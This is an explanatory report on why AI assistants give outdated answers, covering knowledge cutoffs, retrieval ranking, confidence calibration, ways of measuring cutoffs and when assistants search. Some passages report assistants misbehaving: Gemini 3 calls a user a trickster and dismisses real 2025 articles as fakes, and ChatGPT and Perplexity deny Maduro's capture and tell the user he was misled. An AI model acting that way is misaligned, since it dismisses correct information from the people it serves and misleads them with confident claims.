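# Outdated Information in AI Answers: Retrieval, Knowledge Cutoffs and Confidence over Time

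## How a correct answer becomes an outdated one

An outdated answer is one that used to be correct and no longer is. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes give outdated answers because they draw on training text that their developers collected up to some date, and on documents of any age that they look up when someone asks a question. Much of this information was true when it was written, but very little of it is marked with the date it stopped being true.

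### What a model keeps from its training

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer trains it on a huge quantity of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, passage by passage so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The model learns facts as a by-product. After training on thousands of sentences about France, it assigns a high probability to "Paris" as the next word after "The capital of France is", and people loosely say that it knows the fact.

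The model encodes facts about France in its parameters, not in an entry that anyone could look up or correct. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted invented facts into the training text and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each exposure to a fact raised its probability a little, but the gain decayed unless the fact appeared again. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that different sets of parameters can encode the same fact, and that contradictory training text can leave contradictory versions of a fact in one model. When researchers edit a fact directly, answers to related questions often don't change.

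A model may also store a fact but fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95–98% of the facts when given the passage leading up to them. When the researchers asked in other ways and the models did not reason before answering, the same two models failed to recall 25–33% of the facts. The researchers picked only facts that do not change, which made the facts easier in one respect.

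When a fact changes, the training text contains several answers to the same question. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) give the example of the basketball player LeBron James, whom some sentences place on the Cavaliers and others on the Lakers. Training generally ignores the date of each text, so nothing marks which claim is newer. The model ends up with low confidence in either team, which the researchers call averaging. In their tests, a model trained without dates often gave whichever answer had been more prominent over the whole training period. So a model can give an outdated answer even about a change that happened well before its training data ended.

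### The knowledge cutoff

When training ends, a model's parameters stop changing. Tang, Li and colleagues observe in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) that what the parameters hold at that point can be incomplete, incorrect or out of date. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains nothing, or almost nothing. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 as that model's cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives June 2026 for a model released on 1 September. The lag is two or three months at release and grows for as long as people use the model. Anthropic does not plan to retire this one before September 2027, and by then its newest facts will be more than a year old.

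A model's knowledge also becomes sparser in the months before its stated cutoff, because people go on writing about any given month for years afterwards, and little text about the most recent months exists by then. For the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data, while the company's comparison table gives February 2025 as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The effective cutoff for a particular source, meaning the date up to which the model's knowledge of that source is current, may be earlier still, and outsiders can find it only by testing.

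### Looking things up

Developers cannot retrain a large model for every piece of news. Instead, they usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents related to a question and gives them to the model before it answers.

Before anyone asks a question, the system converts the documents in its retrieval corpus, which may be the web, a company's files or an assistant's own stored notes, to plain text and splits the text into passages. It then builds an index from them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this index as holding each passage in two forms: one for exact matches on words, names and numbers, and an embedding, which is a list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system should also keep headings, authorship and timestamps with the text. Those timestamps and any dates in the passages themselves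 are the only information about time in the index.

When a question arrives, the system turns it into a search query and retrieves a broad set of passages whose words or meaning match. A re-ranker, a second model that compares these passages more carefully, then reorders them to put the most useful first. Finally, the system passes the question and the top passages to the model that writes the answer.

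Search that matches by meaning is good at finding the right topic but often fails to find the right version of a document. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a policy document whose owner changes "30 days" to "60 days". A question about the deadline is almost equally similar to both versions, so the search cannot distinguish them without some information about time.

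In a fixed pipeline, the designer decides in advance whether the system will search. In the newer agentic systems that Tang and colleagues review, the model decides while it works on the question, and it also chooses the search terms and when to stop. One method that needs little computation is to ask the model whether it already has the answer and to search only if it does not. However, Tang and colleagues warn that models are poor judges of where their own knowledge ends. Outdated facts make this judgement harder, because the model does have an answer, even if it is no longer correct. When the model makes the wrong decision, the user gets a worse answer and nothing in the output shows why.

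### Three dates and one question

*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) distinguishes three dates that determine whether an answer is outdated: when the model's training data ends, when the retrieved documents were written, and when the user asks the question. The question date determines which answer is correct. In the paper's example, the correct answer to "Where are the next Summer Olympics?" in 2006 was Beijing.

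The same example applies to a model whose training data ends in December 2023. At that time, the next Summer Games were the 2024 Games in Paris. After those Games closed in August 2024, the next host was Los Angeles, in 2028.

| Training data ends | Retrieved document | Question date | Answer to expect | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | none | January 2024 | Paris | Paris |
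| December 2023 | none | 2025 | Paris | Los Angeles |
| December 2023 | article from 2023 | 2025 | Paris | Los Angeles |
| December 2023 | article from late 2024 | 2025 | Los Angeles | Los Angeles |
| December 2024 | article from 2023 | 2025 | Paris or Los Angeles | Los Angeles |

The model has the same parameters and gives the same answer in the first two rows, but the answer is wrong in the second because the Games took place in between. In the third row, the system searches, and the user gets the same wrong answer with a citation. In the last row, the model could have answered correctly from its training, but an old article may lead it to answer Paris instead.

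The International Olympic Committee awarded the 2028 Games to Los Angeles in 2017, so the training data of a model with a 2023 cutoff almost certainly contains the right answer many times. The model lacks only the information that the Paris Games are over, which it could infer from today's date. But it could not use the date to infer who won an election in 2025. That result is not in its training data, so the model has to search or answer that it cannot tell.

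How long an answer stays correct depends on the kind of fact. Zhang and Choi call the length of time a fact stays true its fact duration; "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens" had a duration of four years. They also compared the correct answers in 2018 and 2021 to 322 questions drawn from real searches, all with time-dependent answers, and found that 157, about half, had changed. Two question-answering systems trained on the 2018 answers scored 36% and 38% against those answers, but about 17% against the 2021 answers. Because the sample included only time-dependent questions, these results don't show how often answers change for questions in general. Both systems are also far weaker than current models, but a stronger model with the same cutoff would not have learned the later changes from its training data either.

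### Publication date and validity interval

Preferring the newest document is an obvious defence and often helps, but a document's age is a poor guide to whether it still applies. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, distinguish the date a document was written from its validity interval, the period during which its content holds. The same unaltered document is a good source for a question dated inside that interval and a bad one for a question dated outside it.

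One of their examples comes from American law. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges deferred to federal agencies for four decades, until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. An accurate explanation of *Chevron* written in 1990 was still correct in 2023, while one written in early 2024 was out of date within months. A system that ranked the two by age would have put the newer one first, but after the ruling both were wrong about current law.

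A lawyer writing in 1990 could not have put an end date on the page. The information that a text is no longer valid usually appears elsewhere, in the later decision, guideline or software release that supersedes it. A corpus can therefore have the correct publication date for every document and still not record when any of them expired.

An outdated document, like the 1990 explanation, was correct when it was written, whereas a false document was already wrong, through carelessness or fraud, and a sufficiently careful reader could have caught the error that day. Ahmed and colleagues built 317 test cases from medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms, and each outdated document in them derives from a dated official source. The usual checks on a source are of little use against such documents, because the publisher is reputable and the text is authentic. A model may report the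 text faithfully and still give the user a wrong answer.

### Confidence that does not age

Outdated answers would do less harm if assistants expressed suitable doubt about them. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it gives ten answers at 90% confidence, nine of them should be right.

Models differ a good deal in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a quiz on reading charts and tables and asked for a confidence score with each answer. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98% confidence on average and got 97% of its answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stated 98% on average but got 84% right. A user who saw only the confidence scores could not have told the two apart. The quiz had 34 underlying questions, which is too few to rank models. *ConfidenceBench*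 (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) was a broader test of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, with a score that penalises the distance between stated confidence and the result. Five of the models did worse than they would have by picking one of the four options at random and always stating 25% confidence.

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence on the day its training data ends, and nine are right. Three years later, four of those nine facts have changed. The model gives the same ten answers with the same confidence, but only five are now right. Something similar happened to the two systems that Zhang and Choi tested. Between the 2018 answers and the 2021 answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 13 to 26 percentage points in one system and from 22 to 43 in the other.

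Temporal calibration means that a model's confidence stays accurate as time passes, falling when a fact has probably changed. Lowering confidence in every answer by the same amount would not achieve this, because some facts are more likely to change than others. Dhingra and colleagues point out that in twenty years the capital of Alaska will probably be the same, but its governor is nearly impossible to predict. A model's confidence should therefore stay high for the capital and become very low for the governor.

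### Where the process can fail

The Olympics question, asked in 2025, can go wrong at six points:

1. **The model's sense of the date.** A model that treats the present as early 2024 will answer Paris, even though its training data names the host of 2028.
2. **The decision to search.** A model that already has an answer may not look for a newer one.
3. **Ranking.** Years of articles about Paris as the next host match the question as well as the newer articles do, and may come out on top.
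4. **Use of the document.** With an old article in view, the model may follow it and abandon a correct answer of its own.
5. **Missing records of expiry.** Hardly anyone goes back to mark an old article as superseded, so neither the search system nor the model has an end date to check.
6. **Stated confidence.** The model may give "Paris" in 2025 with the same assurance as in 2023.

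## What training tells a model about its cutoff and today's date

To answer the Olympics question correctly in 2025, a model has to treat the Paris Games as over. It therefore needs some idea of when its knowledge ends and how much time has passed since. Training helps little with either. The training text is full of dates, but the people who wrote it did not know when a developer would stop collecting text or when a user would ask a question.

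### Temporal drift

Language models handle text from after their training period less well than text from within it, and this gap, called temporal drift, widens over time. Lazaridou and colleagues measured it in *Mind the Gap* (2021) by testing language models on text written after their training data ended. According to the summary in *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), the models did worse the later the text was. Lazaridou and colleagues argued that measuring how well a model adapts requires testing it on text later than all of its training data.

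Larger models still have this problem. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and Gemini, among other models, perform worse on data from after the training period. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) used models trained on text from one year and tested them on text from other years. The models did best on nearby years and lost more accuracy on later years than on earlier ones, as one would expect, since an article can describe past events but not future ones. Newer models may even lose accuracy faster. *Asking For An Old Friend* cites experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which newer models were more capable overall but often declined more quickly on questions about the future.

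A model's internal activations contain some information about which facts have changed since its cutoff. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict these changes from the activations. Across six models, the probe ranked a changed fact above an unchanged one 80% to 93% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

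A model cannot have learned about changes after its cutoff, so the probe must pick up something that correlates with change. The kind of fact cannot be the whole explanation, because a probe trained on 17 kinds of relation still averaged 0.82 on an eighteenth. The researchers also compared two groups of questions that the model got wrong in the same way, by naming a former holder of a position. The position had changed hands since the cutoff in one group but not in the other. The probe told the two groups apart with an average score of 0.96.

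### Updating the parameters or retrieving

Developers can respond to drift by changing the model's parameters or by giving it newer documents. Liu, Cao and Li (2026) compared the two approaches in *RAG or Learning?*, using facts that changed between January 2024 and October 2025. They chose ten fast-changing subjects, such as company leadership and sports transfers, and extracted each change from Wikipedia as a dated entry. One series lists the world's richest person as Elon Musk from 8 June 2024, Larry Ellison from 10 September 2025, and Musk again a day later.

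They tested three models whose training data ended before 2024, but tried parameter updates only on the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. Its scores, in per cent of questions answered correctly, were:

| Method | Facts from before 2024 | One recent fact | Several recent facts, one subject | Several recent facts, several subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 46 |
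| Editing individual facts (ROME) | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 45 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 35 | 71 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Simple retrieval | 11 | 80 | 40 | 17 | 45 |
| Chronos | 50 | 92 | 64 | 61 | 51 |

ROME, which rewrites individual facts in the parameters, left the model worse on both old and new facts. Fine-tuning, which here means further training of a small set of added parameters, taught the model many single facts, but the model could rarely combine them and forgot some of what it had known.

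Simple retrieval improved answers about recent facts but made answers about old ones much worse. The entries covered only 2024 and 2025, and models given them mostly failed to use their own correct knowledge of earlier years. GPT-4o's accuracy on the old facts dropped from 61% to 10%.

Chronos, the researchers' own retrieval system, addresses this problem. It first extracts the subjects and the relevant time window from the question. It then scores each entry by a weighted sum of two numbers:

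score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × exp(−Δ/τ)

Here Δ is the time between the entry's date and the question's time window, τ sets how quickly the second term fades, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Next, the system arranges the best entries on a timeline, has the model add older events from memory, and looks for missing entries. Finally, it links entries about the same person or organisation and gives the model the result. Without the step that draws on the model's memory, the GPT-4o version of Chronos fell from 64% to 6% on old facts.

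The formula can favour the wrong entry, as an example from the benchmark shows. For the question of who was the world's richest person on 20 August 2025, the correct entry, Musk, is dated 14 months before that date. The entry for Ellison is dated only three weeks after it, so the time term favours Ellison. The timeline can correct this, provided both entries reach the model.

The results favour retrieval for keeping up with frequent changes. However, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is weak evidence of how well a leading developer could update a current one. Chronos also searched tidy, individually dated entries, and the web is not organised that way.

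### Why a stated cutoff misleads

A single cutoff date suggests that a model knows everything up to that day and nothing after it. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested this with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that has mostly trained on the 2019 version of a Wikipedia page should predict the wording of that version best, and so show the lowest perplexity on it. The researchers proceeded as follows:

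1. They took 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They computed the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and averaged the rest.
4. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

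Three models trained on a public collection called the Pile had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. RedPajama's training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. A user who relied on the 2023 date would have overestimated how current the model was by more than three years.

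Cheng and colleagues then searched the training data and found two causes. The first is imperfect deduplication. Developers run filters to remove repeated documents, but the filters miss many copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. One developer had excluded every page from Wikipedia's own site, but its data still contained Wikipedia text that other sites had copied. Old versions of a page can therefore appear many times in the training data, while the newest usually appears once.

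The second cause is old material in new web crawls. Most developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that collects web pages in successive rounds. A crawl from 2023 gathers whatever is online in 2023, including copies of Wikipedia pages from as early as 2016. In RedPajama's training data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

A comparison of two versions of Pythia supports this account. The makers of the Pile, the first version's training data, deliberately included their copy of Wikipedia three times. The second version was trained on deduplicated data, without the extra copies, and its effective cutoff was earlier. So developers can make a model more current by repeating the newest version of a source, but deduplicating the data can undo this.

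The method needs the probability of every token, which few commercial developers release. The evidence on causes therefore comes from open models with data up to 2023, and outsiders cannot check whether the largest developers have since solved the problem.

### Finding the cutoff with questions

However, anyone can question a commercial model. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose about 8,400 questions from news reports, then picked out the 1,713 usable ones by hand. These were about events from 2021 to 2025, and nobody could have answered them reliably beforehand; one example is the date of an actor's death. Each model answered all 1,713 without searching, and the researchers used an algorithm to look for dates when the quality of the answers suddenly fell.

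For one version of GPT-4o, the drop came in October 2023, the cutoff OpenAI had stated. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, although OpenAI's stated cutoff was July 2024. Asking a model for its cutoff is no substitute for measuring it. GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, which is the cutoff OpenAI gave for the much older GPT-3.5, so the model may have been repeating text about its predecessor. Grok 4 gave a date in late 2023, about a year too early.

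Many models showed two drops in answer quality. Claude Sonnet 4's answers got somewhat worse for news from February 2023 and collapsed for news from December 2024, close to the January 2025 cutoff that Anthropic had stated. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such a model may have been first trained on data up to early 2023 and later given a lighter update. But in their results, at least 13 models from nine companies show a drop in February 2023, and so many developers are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same month. A change in the news questions, or in the web text that all these companies collect, seems at least as likely an explanation.

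The models also differed widely in how often they declined to answer after their last drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the later questions, GPT-OSS-120B 32%, and the small Gemma 3 4B 13%. The last two mostly gave wrong answers instead. Refusals also complicate the measurement, because a developer may have trained a model to decline questions about recent events even when its training data covers them.

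For current models, the best measurements come from finance. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 four-option questions for every month from January 2023 to September 2026, about topics such as interest-rate decisions and share prices in China and the United States. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a line that starts at a high level, falls steadily and then stays at a low level, and took the first month at the low level as the boundary of the model's knowledge. They repeated the calculation on resampled questions to see how much the estimated date varied.

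| Model | Developer's date | Measured boundary | Middle 90% of resampled boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

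Because the boundary is the first month at the low level, a model with full knowledge up to 30 April should have its boundary in May. On this evidence, the developers' dates are roughly right, and OpenAI's are if anything too early. But the boundary marks only the end of the decline in accuracy, which for Claude Haiku 5.5 began in October 2025, eight months before its stated cutoff. The end point also varied by subject, from March 2026 for market movements to August 2026 for economic policy. Google gives a limit of January 2025 for Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge in some domains, more than a year before the model's general cutoff.

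A cutoff also reveals little about how well a model can answer questions about earlier events. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered 37% of the questions for the month before its boundary and 27% of those for the boundary month, when guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from a much higher level. When Li and colleagues asked it for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 American companies, it gave an acceptable figure for 87% of results published before its decline began and 31% of those published after its boundary.

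The results of question-based tests depend on how researchers write the questions. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on questions that a language model had written about scientific papers, and accuracy did not fall after the models' cutoffs. It did fall when the models had to fill in words blanked out of the same papers. Having a model rephrase existing questions also made a known drop disappear. Steady accuracy after the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that a model knows recent events. A clear drop, like those in the two benchmarks above, is harder to attribute to how the questions were written.

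### What developers publish

OpenAI publishes one cutoff date for GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic publishes two, a training data cutoff and a reliable knowledge cutoff. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's *Models overview* gives July 2025 as the training data cutoff and January 2025 as the reliable knowledge cutoff. If someone asked that model about April 2025, the question would fall between the two.

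Anthropic has not consistently applied the useful distinction between a model's training data cutoff and its reliable knowledge cutoff. Its help page lists one date per model, described as the date up to which the model "was trained on data". For Claude Haiku 4.5, that date is the training data cutoff. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it is August 2025, which appears to be the reliable knowledge cutoff, since Anthropic's developer documentation gives January 2026 as the training data cutoff. The dates also change after release. In July 2025, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge as most extensive and reliable up to March 2025, but later that year Pęzik and colleagues recorded a date of January 2025 for the model.

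Anthropic gives June 2026 as both dates for Claude Fable 5.1, but the model may still know June 2026 less well than June 2024. The early decline in Claude Haiku 5.5, another Anthropic model with the same stated month, shows how gradual the loss can be.

### Two notions of the current year

Even a precise cutoff date is not enough for a model to work out how much time has passed since then. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that models have two notions of the present, which come from different stages of training and can differ.

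The researchers measured the first through verb tense. They gave a model the opening "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of possible next words. A model that treats 1960 as past should favour "was" or "were" over "is", "are" or "will". They repeated this year by year and defined the model's tense-based year as the first in which the past forms became less likely than the others.

They tried this on 13 base models, which have been trained on general text but not yet to follow instructions. The year estimated from verb tense differed from the year of the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues. The verb test is a simpler and more accurate way to find out when the training data ended. The comparison is a little unfair to the perplexity method, though, because that method estimates how current a model's knowledge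 of Wikipedia is. If a model with a 2023 cutoff has mostly learned the 2019 version of Wikipedia, 2019 is the correct result for that purpose.

The second notion is the year a model gives when asked for the current year. The researchers used ten prompts, such as a request for a story that begins with the current year. Base models gave inconsistent answers. One small model, OLMo2-1B, averaged 2011 across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered 2023 every time.

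To find out where that year came from, van Adrichem and colleagues changed the example conversations. When they added 200 to every year in them, the model gave the current year as 2223. When they removed every example that contained a year, it gave 2021. The stated year depends heavily on the dates in a fairly small set of conversations, while the tense-based year comes from the far larger body of general text. The two also work differently inside the model. In a larger version of OLMo2, the researchers could change the verb tense by altering a single direction in the activations above the year, but they found no such consistent mechanism for the stated year.

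Many developers put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The researchers tested system prompts dated with every year from 1900 to 2250. In a version of OLMo2-1B that they had trained with a dated system prompt, the stated year matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases, while the tense-based year matched it in 1.7%. Without that training, the stated year matched only about half the time.

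Other models varied widely. With the year in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B always stated it correctly, but its verb tenses matched it for only 1% of the target years. Qwen3.5-27B also stated the year correctly every time, and its tenses matched for 53% of the years, the best result for tense. Gemma 3 27B scored 30% on stating the year and 26% on tense. Training on shifted dates did not reliably change the stated year and the tenses together either, and direct edits to the parameters changed one or the other.

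These results show that a model can state the right date and still treat the years around it as if no time had passed. They do not show that a date in the system prompt is useless. Most of the 351 target years were decades or centuries away from the training data, whereas an assistant in daily use needs a shift of only a year or two. OLMo2-1B's tense-based year was 2029 when the prompt gave 2029, but 2024 when the prompt gave 2041. The study also tested only the choice of a verb in a short fragment, not questions like the one about the next Olympics, where the date would have to change the answer.

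Developers can easily put today's date in the prompt, and the model can use it to estimate how old its information is. How well it does this depends on its training.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, Google gave the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy access to Gemini 3 a day before its release. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* and VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause* report that the model's training data ran through 2024 and that its search tool was off. When Karpathy told the model that it was 17 November 2025, Gemini 3 replied that the year was still 2024 and that he was trying to trick it.

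Karpathy then supplied news articles and images from 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model dismissed them as AI-generated and listed supposed "dead giveaways". It accepted the date only after Karpathy switched on Google Search. It then described itself as suffering from "temporal shock", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

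This is one conversation, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. In related failures since then, some assistants denied the capture of Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro after it had happened, and several models tested for *HALLMARK* (2026) judged genuine recent papers to be fabricated.

The episode also shows that new information in the conversation does not always correct a model. In the third row of the Olympics table, a model gives a wrong answer because it relies on an old article. Here the documents were new and correct, but the model rejected them because they conflicted with its training. A reader commenting on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether this was a side effect of training models to resist manipulation, since attackers often try to convince a model of strange things about its situation. That is a guess, but it would fit the fact that the model rejected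 the date from a user and then accepted it from its own search tool, once Karpathy had turned the tool on.

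## When a model searches the web and how much it reads

Gemini 3 accepted the date only after Karpathy switched on its search tool. Most assistants can now search at any time, and the system decides for each question whether to do so. If it searches, it also decides whether to open any of the pages it finds or to answer from snippets, the short extracts in the list of results. Either decision can lead to an outdated answer.

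### Searching is a decision

Searches cost money and make the user wait, so assistants do not run one for every question. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism describes the usual process in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). An automated routing system uses the prompt and its context to estimate whether the model's stored knowledge is enough to answer. The companies do not disclose how these systems work, and the process probably changes often.

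The results differ widely between assistants. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models and let each decide whether to search. They then repeated the prompts for which a model had searched, this time with search switched off, and had a language model score the factuality of both sets of answers out of 5.

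| Model | Prompts with a search | Factuality with search | Same prompts, search off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

The judge model differed from company to company, so scores can be compared within a row but not between rows. Searching improved the answers of three models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched most often, but its factuality fell slightly.

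Developers influence whether a model searches through the system prompt, but the model itself matters more. Amani and colleagues swapped the search instructions of three OpenAI models, using versions that outsiders had reconstructed and published. The model o4-mini searched for 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with those of GPT-5.3-chat. Giving GPT-5.3-chat o4-mini's instructions raised its searches only from 140 to 169.

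All four models scored higher on the prompts they answered without searching, and Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognising when they do not need to search. But those prompts may have been easier. To find out, the researchers would have had to force the models to search on those prompts too.

Searching every time would avoid missed searches, but it has costs of its own. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer. Some asked about the future, some left out necessary details, and some had a false premise, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" With search available, the average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, however, the models correctly declined to answer 47.7% of the time, down from 54.7%. The researchers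 also calculated a cost per correct response:

cost = Σ (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) / number of correct responses

Correctly declining to answer counts as a correct response here. The average cost doubled from 382 to 765. Most of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact numbers are probably out of date, but developers still have to weigh the same costs.

A model may not search the web even when the user has turned search on. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave in March and April 2025. The logs showed no page visits for 34% of Gemini's answers and 24% of GPT-4o's. The logs may be incomplete, so the true shares could be lower. Assistants now search more often than they did then. Amani and colleagues studied conversations donated by users and found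 that searches became more frequent on all four platforms, although only 6% of all ChatGPT replies in the collection involved one.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, replied that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025" and also suggested that the user had been misled. Claude and Google's assistant did not make this mistake, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

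Wired attributed the errors to the knowledge cutoff, which for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. The Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The Tow Center therefore inferred that inconsistent decisions about when to search had caused the error. It called the error a product defect, whereas Wired had called it expected behaviour.

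The inference is reasonable, but a single retest cannot show what happened in the first conversation. OpenAI may also have changed something in between. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Barrett, found that it no longer made the mistake, and suspected that OpenAI had already patched it. Even so, a patch made within hours would have changed the search system or its instructions.

A Perplexity spokesperson gave Wired a different explanation, saying its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted less computing power to it. If so, the routing error had nothing to do with whether the model knew the answer.

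Both assistants treated Barrett's question as having a false premise. That is the right response to the question about tigers' eggs. But a model has no record of either an invented event or a real one that happened after its cutoff, so it needs a search to tell them apart.

### When only a search can give the answer

The Maduro case is a single event, but *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) measured across many questions how often models search when they need to. The most recent run, in August 2026, tested two OpenAI and two Anthropic models. One set of 783 questions covered fixed facts from before the models' cutoffs, such as who held an office in a given year. A second set of 288 covered only current facts that had changed since the cutoffs, such as who runs a company now. The models could search up to twice per question, but the prompt did not instruct them to.

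On the second set, the models ran a search on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions. They answered none correctly without searching. The last column of the table shows a simple alternative: a program always ran a Google search and gave the same model a summary of the titles and snippets of the top two results.

| Model | Questions with a search | Correct answers | Correct with the Google program |
|---|---|---|---|
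| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

Missed searches explain only some of GPT-5-mini's errors. It was right about 78% of the time when it searched, so searching on every question with the same success would have raised its accuracy from 68% to about 78%. The Google program scored about ten points higher still. It used a different search engine and different search terms, and either could account for the remaining gap.

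Kale had two annotators sort a sample of the wrong answers that followed a search. For GPT-5-mini and the two Claude models, 39–45% of these errors began with a poor search query and 40–48% with outdated or inadequate sources. The model had found good evidence and misused it in only 11–16%. (GPT-5 is omitted because its percentages add up to more than 100.) A typical poor query left out the date. When asked who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, a model searched for "OKF CEO" and named a later chief executive. In Kale's example of misused evidence, a model was asked about the host of the latest Summer Olympics. It found a list of all the host cities, which included Paris in 2024, but answered Tokyo.

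On the fixed facts, search raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 52% to 85% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 41% to 75%. The paper also reports gains for the two larger models, but its tables give different figures for their accuracy without search. When GPT-5-mini searched, it corrected 246 wrong answers and changed 26 right answers to wrong ones.

The models also stated their confidence in each answer about a fixed fact. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8 to 14 percentage points without search, depending on the model, and 17 to 27 points with it. Kale concludes that access to search makes models overconfident. Overconfidence cannot fully explain the gap, because a model that gets 85% of its answers right can overstate its accuracy by at most 15 points on average, and the reported gap for GPT-5-mini was 27. Either it gave many correct answers with low confidence or some of the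 figures are wrong. The accuracy gains are better supported than the finding about confidence.

### Answering from snippets

The Google program did well without opening any pages, and models often work the same way. *LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) tested 13 models on questions about news from November and December 2025, allowing up to five searches and five page visits per question. Every model searched more often than it opened a page. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, averaged 3.4 searches and 0.6 page visits per question. Models that opened more pages did not reliably answer better. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro opened equally few pages but scored 72.5% and 60.5%, while GPT-OSS-120B opened 1.6 per question and scored 27%.

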